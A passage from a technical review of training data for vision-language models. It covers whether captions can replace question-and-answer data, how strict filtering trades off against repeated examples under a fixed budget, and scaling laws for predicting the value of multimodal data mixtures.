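The clearest exception is MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, where the score fell from 0.751 to 0.700 without question data, while the other eight general benchmarks rose by 0.1 pp on average. This 5 pp drop is too large to put down to ordinary variation, and it recurred in the study's second set of experiments. Both runs without question data fell on MMBench, by 2.7 and 5.5 pp, while the run that kept the question data lost 0.1 pp.

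The questions in the synthetic run contain only information from the captions, yet the model trained on them scored 0.737 on MMBench, recovering about three quarters of the drop in score. Most of the MMBench effect therefore seems to come from the form of the data rather than from missing information. Practice at choosing among options can't be the whole reason, because the caption-only model did about as well as the baseline on AI2D and MMStar, which are also multiple-choice.

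The synthetic and caption-only runs give the fairest test of form because both draw on the same captions. The question form was 0.8 pp better on the general image benchmarks and 1.4 pp worse on the in-house tasks. These small differences in opposite directions suggest that form matters little on average at this scale.

Questions rebuilt from captions can replace the originals with negligible loss only on the general benchmarks. On one in-house test of understanding phone screens, the score fell from 0.381 with the original questions to 0.280 with the rebuilt ones. Scores also fell by 5.3 percentage points for locating text in images and by 4.7 for reading tables. These tasks depend on exact positions and small details, which a caption writer may well skip.

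Three features of the design limit what a null result can mean:

- The caption-only model still saw task data. The 15% of "other" data includes text recognition, grounding and screen operation, which comes to about 15 billion tokens of practice at following requests.
- The new captions probably held more information than the questions they replaced, because the prompt asked for all identifiable content, word-for-word transcription and spatial relationships. If knowledge content drives performance, the caption-only run should have beaten the baseline. It didn't, so either the extra content was worth little or it made up for something lost with the questions.
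- The stated budget is 4.33 billion samples or about 100 billion tokens, which is 23 tokens per sample. That is too few for an image and a caption, so the token count may leave out images, and it is hard to be sure how closely the runs matched.

In a smaller experiment, *CompCap* (Chen, Shukla and colleagues, 2024) replaced between 0% and 100% of the questions about the roughly 18,000 chart images in the ChartQA training set with model-written captions, leaving the rest of the instruction-tuning data unchanged. Captions raised ChartQA scores more effectively than questions did, and they also improved results on documents and infographics. But when captions replaced all the questions, the 13-billion-parameter model became much worse at following ChartQA's instructions. The rest of its tuning data included many questions about other images, so practice on those did not fully carry over to charts.

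### Denser captions

If the form of the task matters little, Zou and colleagues' proposed measure, knowledge density, might explain why some data work better. They define it as the number of distinct semantic elements in a training sample, such as objects, attributes, relations, events and facts. They estimate it by having a language model list these elements from the sample's text.

To raise it, they first had a multimodal model label each image with its category, main objects and distinguishing details. They then paired images from the same broad category that differed in the details, and used a model to discard pairs whose connection it could not explain simply to a young child. A model then wrote one long caption for each pair, describing and comparing the images. They also built interleaved samples, in which a model wrote one continuous text that included three or more related images.

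They trained four models on about 50 billion tokens each:

| Tests | Baseline | Pair captions replace captions and questions | Interleaved text replaces captions and questions | Pair captions replace captions, questions stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General image benchmarks | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.572 | 0.602 |
| In-house image tasks | 0.397 | 0.416 | 0.378 | 0.440 |
| General text benchmarks | 0.496 | 0.509 | 0.521 | 0.528 |
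| In-house text tasks | 0.656 | 0.672 | 0.661 | 0.664 |

The best image model used pair captions and kept the original questions. It gained 1.0 pp on the general image benchmarks, about as much as the baseline gained when its tokens doubled from 50 billion to 100 billion (0.593 to 0.602). That would be a useful gain, since the change needs no new images.

However, two thirds of the average gain comes from MM-Vet, a small set of open-ended questions, and without MM-Vet the average gain is 0.4 pp. On the in-house image tasks, two thirds of the 4.3 pp gain comes from two screen tests. Scores on those tasks also look unstable between experiments. The baseline scored 0.747 on information extraction with 50 billion training tokens and 0.429 with 100 billion. More training should not lower the score by 32 pp, so the test or its scoring probably changed.

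The comparison between the two pair-caption runs is a bigger problem for the paper's thesis. The run that also replaced the questions had more of the supposedly denser data, yet it scored 1.1 pp lower on the general image benchmarks and 2.4 pp lower on the in-house image tasks. On locating text in images, it scored 0.466 against 0.665. If density drove performance and form were secondary, this run should have scored higher, but it did so only on the in-house text tasks.

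The measure itself also has trouble. Pair-caption samples contain 32 elements on average and conventional ones 22, an increase of 45%. But a pair contains two images, so if the conventional samples contain one each, the count per image fell from 22 to 16. Density per token is what matters under a fixed token budget. Let an image take $v$ tokens and its text $w$ tokens, and suppose generously that a pair caption is no longer than a single one. The pair then holds more elements per token only if

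$$\frac{32}{2v+w} > \frac{22}{v+w}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w > 1.2\,v$$

At 256 tokens per image, pairing would raise the density per token only if the text exceeded about 300 tokens. Ordinary captions are shorter, so pairing would lower it.

Pair captions can also be much longer. In the example Zou and colleagues print, two captions totaling under 90 words become a joint caption of more than 400. One of the originals is a headline that names an actress and a film. The joint caption drops both names and adds general remarks about warmth and human relationships. Under the extraction prompt, statements about mood and atmosphere also count as elements, so text like this could score as dense while holding fewer facts.

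Zou and colleagues also meant the interleaved run to raise density, but it did worst on images. They suggest that its long texts matched the pictures less precisely, which is plausible, since their example turns five photographs of food into a story about a mother cooking dinner. But they report no density for the interleaved data, and two measured densities are too few to establish their claim that performance tracks semantic coverage more closely than task diversity. They also did not vary the number of tasks. Because they tested the denser data at only one budget and one model size, the experiments provide little evidence about scaling, the subject of the paper's title.

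The simpler idea, that better text for the same images helps, has better support. *CapRL++* (2026) trains a captioning model by reinforcement learning, uses it to rewrite captions, and compares the results with the captions of two widely used datasets on identical images. Models pretrained on the new captions did more than 2% better. Both the old and new texts are captions, so the gain must come from what they contain. In the main *CompCap* experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced about 15% of the instruction-tuning examples with captioned charts, collages, tables and similar images, and gained 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points on 11 benchmarks. That test changed the images as well as the text, and it kept the number of examples the same, not the number of tokens.

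### Why an instruction-heavy mixture could still win

Farina and colleagues found that instruction-heavy mixtures have a growing lead, which does not necessarily contradict the vivo result because the two experiments changed different things. Zou and colleagues changed the text but kept the images fixed, while increasing the share of instruction data in DCVLM also changes the sources, images and tasks.

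The images are probably the most important difference. Public instruction datasets are full of charts, scanned pages, geometry problems and screenshots, while public caption sets are mostly web photographs. A model that sees more charts should get better at charts, whether the text beside them is a question or a description. This would explain why the choice between instruction and caption data matters in DCVLM and hardly matters at vivo. It also fits the widening lead, since a model can keep learning from more varied material for longer.

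The captions differ too. Zou and colleagues replaced questions with long, model-written descriptions. A public pool of caption data also contains many short web captions, some no better than the one for the Suzuki bracket. A caption-heavy mixture may therefore perform worse because many of its captions are poor, in which case rewriting them might close much of the gap without adding any questions.

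The two studies also tested ranges of instruction data that barely overlap. If vivo's text recognition, grounding and screen data count as instruction data, as they probably would in DCVLM, then the baseline had 32% instruction data and the caption-only run had 15%. DCVLM's best mixture has 70%. Zou and colleagues can't rule out that going from 32% to 70% helps, and DCVLM's result doesn't imply that going from 15% to 32% does.

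Practice at answering in the right format is a weaker explanation. A model learns an answer format quickly, so any advantage from practice should be largest in short runs. But the instruction-heavy mixture reportedly did worst at the smallest scale.

Evidence from models that learn text and images together from scratch suggests that question-and-answer data has diminishing returns. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), training on 20 billion tokens of question-and-answer data plus 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned images or plain text gave better question answering than training on 100 billion tokens of question-and-answer data alone. DCVLM's models start from a trained language model and so already have much of what plain text would teach, which may be why they can benefit from 70% instruction data. Every run in the *Beyond Language Modeling* comparison included some question-and-answer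 data, so it doesn't show that a model can do without it.

Three earlier mixture studies have the same confound as DCVLM, because none of them held the images fixed while changing the form of the text. Apple's *MM1* (2024) compared captions, interleaved documents and plain text, and chose a ratio of 5:5:1. Its successor, *MM1.5* (2024), compared mixtures after instruction tuning and chose 50:10:40, cutting interleaved documents from 45% to 10% and raising plain text from 10% to 40%. The best mixture depended partly on when the developers measured it. *Cambrian-1* (2024), an open VLM project, varied only the balance among instruction sources, by capping the number of examples from each source. Across four caps, the total data grew from 4.0 to 6.4 million examples and the average score stayed between 53.7 and 54.3, while scores on a test of three-dimensional spatial understanding ranged from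 54.7 to 60.4.

### An experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would vary content and form independently. The same strong model would list the facts visible in two sets of images, one from caption datasets and one from instruction datasets. Each set would be used in two training runs, one with the facts written as descriptions and one with them written as questions and answers, and all four runs would have equal numbers of image and text tokens. If the content explanation is right, the images from instruction datasets should give better results in either form. If the form of the task matters, questions and answers should give better results than descriptions on both sets of images.

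A fifth run would use questions that people wrote while looking at the images. If the model trained on these scores higher than the one trained on the rebuilt questions, captions leave out something that matters for training. Based on the vivo results, the first places to look for it would be screens, tables and the position of text.

The rest of the mixture should contain no task data, or the runs will repeat the problem with vivo's caption-only model. All five models should get the same short round of instruction tuning and be tested before and after it, to separate what a model knows from whether it can answer in the expected form. At DCVLM's medium scale, three seeds of each run would take about 9,600 H100 hours, roughly half the estimated hours for a single run at the largest scale. Since the ranking of mixtures in DCVLM changed as the number of training tokens grew, the four main runs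 would also need repeating at 100 billion tokens, which would take about another 10,000 hours.

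## When does stricter filtering beat more data?

Filtering raises the average quality of a training set but also shrinks it, so under a fixed training budget the model sees each remaining example more often. Strict filtering is worthwhile when the pool contains a lot of poor material and the budget is small relative to the pool. It stops being worthwhile on a long enough run, because the model learns less from an example each time it sees it again. Most VLM developers now train on collections that other people have already cleaned, and the simple filters researchers have tried on those collections help little or not at all.

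### Large gains on raw web data

The best evidence for filtering comes from *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), the predecessor of DCVLM. *DataComp* collected 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It removed explicit and offensive material, blurred faces and dropped near-copies of test images, but otherwise left the pool raw. Participants in the filtering track choose a subset, train CLIP on it and test the model on 38 classification and retrieval tasks. Training processes as many pairs as the pool contains, so a subset a tenth the size of the pool is repeated ten times.

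CLIP doesn't write text but learns to match pictures with captions, using an image encoder $g$ and a text encoder $h$. For a batch of $B$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, let $\sigma_{ij} = \exp\langle g(x_i), h(y_j)\rangle$ measure how similar image $i$ is to caption $j$. Leaving out a learned scaling factor, training minimises

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{\sigma_{ii}}{\sum_{j}\sigma_{ij}} + \log\frac{\sigma_{ii}}{\sum_{j}\sigma_{ji}}\right]$$

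CLIP's training loss is lower when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. To classify a photograph without further training, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the class whose text is closest.

The simplest strong filter in DataComp uses an existing model, OpenAI's CLIP. It scores each pair by the similarity between image and caption (the CLIP score) and keeps the top 30%. A stricter filter also requires that the image resemble those in ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 object classes, and keeps about 11% of the pool. Average scores over the 38 tasks, in per cent, were:

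| Pairs in pool and pairs seen | No filter | CLIP score, top 30% | CLIP score and ImageNet-like images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 13.2 | 17.3 | 14.4 |
| 128 million | 25.8 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| 1.28 billion | 43.7 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| 12.8 billion | 62.1 | 65.0 | 66.3 |

At the largest scale, the stricter filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2%. The model trained on the filtered data also beat a larger CLIP model, which scored 78.5% after training on LAION-2B, another filtered web collection, with about nine times as much compute. Smaller random subsets of the pool did worse, so the gain came from which pairs the filter kept.

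Training repeats the stricter filter's pairs about nine times at every scale, but that filter did worse than the other on the smallest pool and better on the largest. Pool size may not be the only reason, because the model also grew between those scales. Still, repetition probably does less harm in a large pool, and the next set of experiments helps explain why.

### How good examples wear out

DataComp always sets the training budget equal to the pool size, so its results don't cover a team that trains for longer on the same data. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) kept DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs but trained a small CLIP model for between 32 million and 640 million pairs, counting repeats, and averaged its scores on 18 tasks.

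The first test used the filter behind the LAION collections, which keeps pairs with a CLIP score above 0.28, about 10% of this pool. At 128 million pairs seen, the model trained on filtered data beat the one trained on the unfiltered pool by 7.5 percentage points. Its scores then flattened, and beyond about 450 million pairs the unfiltered pool did better. By that point the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair three or four times.

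They then varied how much of the pool to keep, ranking pairs by CLIP score:

| Pairs seen | Best share of the pool to keep | Passes over the kept pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 million | 10–20% | 1.3–2.5 |
| 128 million | 30% | 3.3 |
| 640 million | 40% | 12.5 |

The best filter loosens as the budget grows, but slowly. When the budget rose twentyfold, the best share of data to keep rose only two- to fourfold, so the model at the largest budget still did best when it trained on the kept data many times. However, the loosest filter tested kept 40% of the data, and a looser one might have done better at 640 million.

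To predict the best cut without trying each one, Goyal and colleagues start from the same kind of fixed-size law that the DCVLM comparison of mixtures used. After $n$ examples the error is

$$y = a\,n^{b} + d, \qquad b < 0$$

where $d$ is the error left after unlimited training, $a$ is a constant for the task, and a more negative $b$ means more useful data. Writing $e = y - d$ for the part of the error that training can still remove, the effect of one more example is

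$$\frac{de}{dn} = \frac{b\,e}{n}$$

So far each example counts the same however often the model has seen it. Goyal and colleagues add the assumption that usefulness decays exponentially with repetition. On pass $k+1$ the exponent is

$$b_{k+1} = b \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the half-life, the number of repeats after which an example is half as useful. Adding up the effect of each pass over a pool of $N$ examples gives

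$$e_k = a\,N^{b_1}\prod_{j=2}^{k}\left(\frac{j}{j-1}\right)^{b_j}$$

They split the best 40% of the pool into four buckets of about 12.8 million pairs each, trained a model on each bucket for ten passes, and fitted the constants. The exponent was −0.18 for the best bucket and −0.10 for the worst. After four passes, the best bucket was less useful than the worst.

If the exponent halves every four passes (an illustrative half-life, chosen to fit that crossing), the best bucket's exponent is −0.18 on the first pass, −0.15 on the second, −0.13 on the third, −0.11 on the fourth and −0.09 on the fifth. From the fifth pass on, a fresh pair from the worst bucket, with an exponent of −0.10, lowers the error more than another pass over a pair from the best. The same half-life would also produce the plateau. Ten passes over the best bucket cut the removable error by about 22% from its level after one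 pass, and endless repetition would cut it by only 23%. Ten times as much fresh data of the same quality would cut it by 34%.

In the law for a mixture of $p$ equal buckets, the exponent on each pass is the average of the buckets' exponents, and each half-life is $p$ times as long. The half-life is longer because CLIP's loss compares every image with the other captions in its batch, and in a larger pool a repeated image is more likely to be compared with new captions. This is also a plausible reason why the stricter DataComp filter did better on larger pools.

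These two rules let Goyal and colleagues predict the error on a mixture from runs on the separate buckets. For ImageNet, with pairs ranked by a score that ignores text inside the images, they predicted that the top 10% of the pool would work best up to about 100 million pairs seen, the top 20% from there to about 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Their test runs on mixtures came close to the predicted curves. A version of the law also fitted existing CLIP models that had seen up to 34 billion pairs.

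The exact percentages shouldn't be carried over to other projects. All the new runs used one batch size, and Goyal and colleagues don't know whether constants fitted on 128 million pairs hold for a pool a hundred times larger. A VLM that writes answers has a different loss and doesn't get new mismatched captions each time the data repeats, so its half-lives have to be measured separately. The order of decisions should still carry over. A team has to know its token budget before it can choose a filtering threshold, and a threshold copied from a shorter run will probably be too strict.

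### Giving good examples more weight instead

A team can also keep the whole pool and show the model the best examples more often. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra et al., 2026) compared these options on the smallest DataComp pool, of which 11.5 million pairs were still online. The mix in the last row adds a second copy of the top 30% to the full pool, so those pairs make up about 46% of what the model sees.

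| Training data | 12.8 million pairs seen | 102 million pairs seen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 15.8 | 17.3 |
| Whole pool plus a second copy of the top 30% | not reported | 19.6 |

The filter that gained 2.3 pp in the short run lost 1.7 pp in the long one, as expected from the half-life argument. In the long run, the model trained on the filtered subset saw each pair about 30 times, while the model trained on the whole pool saw each pair about nine times. The averages for the long runs vary by about 1 pp between seeds, which is too much to show whether the mix beat the whole pool. ImageNet accuracy varied by at most 0.2 pp and showed the same order, with 9.8% for the mix, 9.0% for the whole pool and 7.3% for the filtered subset.

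Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that the mix works because a pair can score low either because its caption is wrong or because the pair is correct but hard for the scoring model. OpenAI's CLIP handles recent subjects such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle badly because they came after its training data, so a strict filter built on it is likely to drop good pictures of them. Giving such pairs less weight instead of dropping them leaves the new model a chance to learn them.

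Some of the benefit of filtering with OpenAI's pretrained model may come from the 400 million other pairs it was trained on. To test this, Nicolicioiu and colleagues had the model being trained filter its own data. It trained on the whole pool for 12.8 million pairs, scored every pair, gave the top 30% or 40% double weight, trained again, and repeated this for eight rounds. These models averaged 19.2 and 19.5, and a new model trained from the start on the final mix averaged 19.7, about the same as with OpenAI's filter. So most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on outside data, at least on this small pool. These comparisons leave out the compute for scoring, which a team could instead use for training.

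### What more data does for rare concepts

The half-life law treats a bucket as uniform, but a web pool contains far more pictures of cats than of wormsnakes. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, mostly class names and nouns, appear in five training collections of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. A pair counted only if its caption contained the concept and a tagging model also found it in the image.

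Across 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, performance on a concept rose roughly in a straight line as its number of examples grew exponentially. For accuracy this means

$$\text{accuracy}(f) \approx \alpha + \gamma \log_{10} f$$

where $f$ is the number of examples of the concept and $\gamma$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. The trend was still there after they removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million, though scores fell a lot. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million entirely synthetic pairs.

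Uniform scaling multiplies every concept's count by the same factor, so accuracy rises equally on all concepts and the gap between common and rare ones stays the same. If one concept has 100 examples and another has 100,000, multiplying the whole collection by ten adds 900 examples of the first and 900,000 of the second, and raises accuracy on each by $\gamma$. Adding only the 900 rare examples would give the rare concept the same gain with about a thousandth of the added data. More generally, one more example of a concept raises accuracy on it by about $\gamma/(f \ln 10)$, which is inversely proportional to $f$, the number of examples of that concept already in the collection.

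Over two thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the training collections. Crawling more of the web is unlikely to fix this, since concept counts in the four collections used for CLIP correlated at 0.63 to 0.97 even though the collections differed greatly in size and cleaning method. Udandarao and colleagues built a test set of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet.

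The formula probably overstates how persistent the gap is. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so accuracy on common concepts must eventually level off while accuracy on rare ones keeps improving. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrows as models improve. The evidence also comes from comparing different concepts, and rare ones may be harder for other reasons. For example, two similar snakes are harder to tell apart than a cat and a bus, however many pictures there are. A direct test would add training examples of a few rare concepts and measure the change in accuracy.

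Filters that score image-text agreement don't address this shortage and may make it worse. The scoring model was also trained on few images of wormsnakes, so it may give a correct caption a low score. The filter would then remove examples of rare concepts at a higher rate than examples of common ones.

### Why collections that are already clean gain less

DCVLM's filters may have gained nothing because its pool was already clean. DCVLM also trained VLMs, whereas DataComp trained CLIP models, but that difference is probably not the reason. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, applied filters to DataComp's raw pool of 128 million pairs and trained VLMs on the filtered data.

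Their own filter is a small VLM that outputs a quality score. They trained it on real images paired with texts that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote at four levels of quality, from an unrelated caption to a full and accurate one. Each filter they compared kept 30% of the pool, about 6 billion tokens, and each VLM trained on 5 billion, so almost no data was repeated. On five sets of questions about images, the VLM trained with their filter averaged 31.3, against 28.7 for a strong CLIP-based filter and 27.4 to 30.4 for four others. The choice of filter therefore matters a good deal for a VLM when the pool is raw, though these scores don't compare filtering with training on the raw pool.

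Filtering helps less on a clean pool because there is less to remove. Suppose poor examples teach nothing but still use up tokens, and the exponent $\beta$ in the standard scaling law is 0.28, its value for text. If 70% of a raw pool is poor, a perfect filter multiplies the useful tokens by 3.3 and cuts the loss due to limited training by about 29%. If only 3% is poor, it cuts that loss by less than 1%. Real filters also remove some good examples, and on a clean pool these can easily outnumber the bad ones removed.

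FineVision is a good example of a clean pool because of how Wiedmann and colleagues built it. For each source dataset, a Claude model working as an agent analysed the annotations, planned how to turn them into conversations and wrote a conversion script. A person reviewed every script and checked random samples of the output. Automated steps then discarded corrupted images and empty answers, and a copy-detection model flagged near-identical pictures so that the team could merge overlapping datasets. The language models' ratings cover four scales:

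- formatting, meaning whether the text is clean and readable
- relevance, meaning whether the answer addresses the question
- visual dependency, meaning whether the question needs the image at all
- image-question correspondence, meaning whether the image contains what the question needs

Wiedmann and colleagues filtered their data by each of four ratings at several thresholds and trained a 460-million-parameter model on what remained. Stricter thresholds generally did no better than the full collection. The full collection also did best when they required all four ratings to pass a threshold at once. They conclude only that these particular ratings make poor filters. Other teams report gains from more targeted methods, such as keeping the hardest instructions or checking whether text and image agree.

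Repetition probably doesn't explain Farina and colleagues' null result, because their pool is so large that even a strict filter would leave plenty of unseen data. Their scores, like FineVision's, may not track how much a model learns from an example.

Other work from 2026 also suggests that the scores are a problem. Xie and colleagues criticise open projects for relying heavily on quality filters while neglecting the difficulty and variety of examples. *Evian* (2026), a paper on checking instruction data, argues that most filters still use shallow measures of quality, which miss subtle errors of logic and fact. A chart question with a fluent, relevant but wrong answer would pass all of FineVision's text-based checks. Quality scores also can't find duplicates, since two copies of a good example score equally well. The starting corpus in *20/20 Vision Language Models* contains many duplicates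 because it combines overlapping public datasets.

### A global threshold changes the mixture

The side effect of a strict filter on the mixture is easy to calculate. If category $c$ has a share $w_c$ of the collection and a fraction $r_c$ of it passes the filter, its new share is

$$w'_c = \frac{w_c\,r_c}{\sum_k w_k\,r_k}$$

Consider a hypothetical collection with 40% general questions, 40% charts and 20% mathematics, and pass rates of 80%, 60% and 30%. After filtering, the shares are 52%, 39% and 10%, so the share of mathematics has halved without anyone intending it.

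FineVision's ratings differ between categories in this way. Mathematics scores lower on all four scales. Plain transcription scores high on visual dependency but lower on formatting and relevance, perhaps because a faithful copy of a messy receipt looks like badly formatted text. Charts and tables score high on correspondence and lower on visual dependency, while captions show the reverse. Requiring high marks on all four scales therefore penalises nearly every category for features of the task itself. This may be part of why the combined filter failed, since a worse mixture could have hidden a real benefit from removing bad examples.

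DataComp tested a filter that keeps only image-text pairs whose captions contain ImageNet class names. With 1.28 billion pairs seen in training, the filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 56.1% but lowered the score for matching images with captions from 41.9% to 35.2%. The average over all 38 tasks still rose, from 43.7 to 46.6, so the loss doesn't show in the average.

Text inside images is a particular problem for filters based on CLIP scores, because a photograph of a sign whose caption repeats the sign scores high even if nothing else in the picture is worth learning. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), which describes an entry to the DataComp challenge, reduces this effect by scoring a mirrored copy of each image, in which the text is hard to read. That makes sense for a model that should recognise objects, but it may remove useful training examples for a VLM that should read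 receipts. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, their own filter was the best on average but scored 32.5 on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, while a filter that judged only the quality of the caption text scored 35.2.

Wiedmann and colleagues cite Pouget and others (2024), who found that keeping only English image-text pairs raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but worsened the model's cultural understanding and its performance for poorer groups.

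In *Filter Like You Test*, Shechter and Carmon (2025) deliberately change the mixture by filtering with a scoring model trained on signals from the training sets of downstream tasks. An example's score reflects how much it helps on those tasks, so the result depends on which tasks the developer picks.

A developer who wants to remove bad examples without changing the mix of categories can set the threshold separately within each category and then restore the original shares. The 2023 DataComp entry did something similar, rebalancing the data as a final step after filtering. The drawback is that the smallest or worst-rated categories must either keep some poor examples or repeat their good ones more often.

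A control run would show which effect a global filter is having. A team could train on a second set, made by randomly removing as many examples from each category as the filter did. Both sets would then have the same category shares and the same amount of repetition. If the filtered run performs better, the filter is removing bad examples. If the two perform equally well but both differ from the unfiltered run, the difference comes from the new mixture or the extra repetition.

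## Can the value of a mixture be predicted before training?

Researchers can fit a formula to small training runs and use it to predict the validation loss (loss on data held out of training) of a larger run on a new mixture, usually to within about 3%. The fitted constants transfer poorly to other models and data, and a good prediction of loss is a weak guide to accuracy on a particular task.

Most of the evidence comes from native multimodal models, which learn from text and images together from scratch. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues) compares a model of about 1 billion parameters trained this way with one that started from a trained language model. The native model caught up on captions within 100 billion tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and interleaved documents. Most VLMs start from a trained language model, so a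 mixture that suits a native model probably contains more plain text than these VLMs need.

### Adding the mixture to the basic law

Khandelwal and colleagues fit the basic scaling law separately to text, images and audio, counting only each modality's own tokens. This formula alone would imply that mixing in other data never affects the loss on images, so they replace the parameter count $N$ and the token count $D$ with effective amounts that depend on the mixture.

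The effective model size covers capacity sharing, the idea that other data use up part of a model that could have served the target modality. If modality $m$ has a share $h_m$ of the mixture, then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N \exp\big(c_m(1-h_m)\big)$$

The coefficient $c_m$ is negative when other data take up room. The exponential comes from assuming that each further point of other data shrinks the effective model by the same proportion. The fitted values give:

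| Modality | $c_m$ | Effective size at a 50% share | Effective size at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.457 | 0.80 N | 0.66 N |
| Images | −0.846 | 0.66 N | 0.47 N |
| Audio | −1.873 | 0.39 N | 0.19 N |

An 8-billion-parameter model that gets 10% of its tokens from images would therefore have the same image loss as a 3.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same image tokens alone, if nothing else interfered. The figure for text at a 10% share is an extrapolation, because every fitted run that included plain text drew at least half its tokens from it.

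The effective number of tokens covers transfer, which is the help or harm that other data do to learning. Let $v_{k\to m}$ be the effect of modality $k$ on modality $m$. Then

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D_m \exp\Big(\sum_{k\neq m} v_{k\to m}\,h_k\Big)$$

The exponential keeps the number of effective tokens positive. A simpler formula that added or subtracted a fraction of the other tokens could make it negative for a small amount of audio alongside a huge amount of text.

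In a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, images make up 9%. The fitted coefficient from images to text is −0.558, and the text tokens count as about 950 billion. The coefficient from text to images is similar (−0.583), but text makes up 91% of the mixture, so the image tokens count as only 59 billion. Images interfere most with audio (−0.795).

Repetition needs its own correction, because image and audio collections are often too small for one pass. If a model sees $D_{\text{unq}}$ different tokens $r$ times each, Khandelwal and colleagues count them as $D_{\text{unq}}\,\phi(r)$ fresh tokens, where

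$$\phi(r) = 1 + R\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/R}\right)$$

The constant $R$ is the most that endless repetition can add, measured in fresh passes. It is about 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio. Each pass is then worth this fraction of a pass over fresh data:

| Pass | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 63% | 76% |
| 3 | 23% | 43% |
| 4 | 9% | 24% |
| 5 | 3% | 14% |

The full law keeps the effective model size from above and multiplies the effective tokens by the repetition factor:

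$$L_m = E_m + A_m\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha_m} + B_m\,D_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta_m}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = \phi(r)\,D_{\text{unq}}\,\exp\Big(\sum_{k\neq m} h_k\,v_{k\to m}\Big)$$

With a single modality and no repetition, this is the basic law again.

Repeated image data loses value much sooner than repeated text, which can be seen about four times with little loss. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from their architecture, since similar models also overfit repeated text faster. Model size matters too, although $\phi$ does not account for it. In their two smallest models, 5 billion image tokens seen twice did almost as well as 10 billion fresh ones, but in the largest, 5 billion seen five times did worse than 15 billion fresh ones. By the earlier estimate, a 200-billion-token run makes nearly three passes through FineVision, and the image value of $R$ would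 reduce that run to about 130 billion effective tokens. Repetition would then be a more plausible explanation for FineVision's deficit at 8 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that this value of $R$ holds for question-and-answer data.

### The runs behind the fit

Khandelwal and colleagues fitted 26 constants to 268 training runs, which took about 300,000 hours on Nvidia GH200 chips. All the models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network's blocks. They come in six sizes, from 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters, which differ only in layer width. The largest model uses 2.6 billion parameters for each token.

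The longest runs used 150 billion tokens. Some runs used only one modality. Others mixed 5 to 25 billion image or audio tokens into a total of 100 billion, or repeated 5 billion image or audio tokens up to five times. Runs with all three modalities used 100 billion text tokens and divided another 50 billion between images and audio. Each run used one random seed, because a check with three seeds showed less than 0.3% variation in loss.

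### Understanding images and generating them

The image data came from the captioned images used to train *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5*. In half the examples the model learned to predict the caption from the image, and in the other half it learned to predict the image from the caption. The coefficient of −0.583 from text to images combines both tasks.

When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the image terms separately, they got coefficients of +0.400 for understanding images and −0.716 for generating them. In the mixture with 1 trillion text tokens, the 100 billion image tokens would count as 144 billion for understanding and 52 billion for generation. The pooled coefficient is negative, probably because a picture takes far more tokens than its caption.

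A VLM that answers in text needs to understand images but not generate them, so the positive coefficient is the relevant one. A developer who relied on the pooled value would cut plain text from the mixture for the wrong reason. The split is weak evidence, though, because Khandelwal and colleagues report it in a footnote without an error range, and their refit left the capacity coefficient for images at its pooled value.

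Whether adding text helps or hurts image generation also depends on the model. *Beyond Language Modeling* describes models trained on combinations of 0 to 100 billion text tokens and 0 to 100 billion multimodal tokens, in steps of 25 billion. With the amount of image data fixed, adding text consistently improved image generation, and adding images barely changed text performance. Those models have separate layers for text and images and generate images by removing noise, whereas Khandelwal and colleagues' models predict images token by token and send all modalities through the same experts. Either difference could explain why text improved image generation in the first set of models but interfered with it in the second.

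The wording of captions also matters. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, adding silent video to the training text slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text, while adding captioned web images made it worse, probably because captions read unlike ordinary web pages. Model-written captions differed more from web text than the original captions did, and they hurt text prediction more but improved answers about images. The images in Khandelwal and colleagues' runs also had model-written captions, which may account for some of the −0.558 from images to text.

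Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, found that training on images slightly helped models learn text. They trained mixture-of-experts models that take images as input but aren't trained to predict them, using 250 billion text tokens and 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens. Adding the multimodal tokens raises training compute by 10%, 20% or 30%. According to their fit, matching a text-only model's text loss takes only 4.7%, 9.8% or 16.9% more total compute, so the mixed models need 5–10% less compute on text tokens to reach the same loss. The fit assumes the best model size for each compute budget, so the saving may not hold at a fixed size.

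### How well the predictions held up

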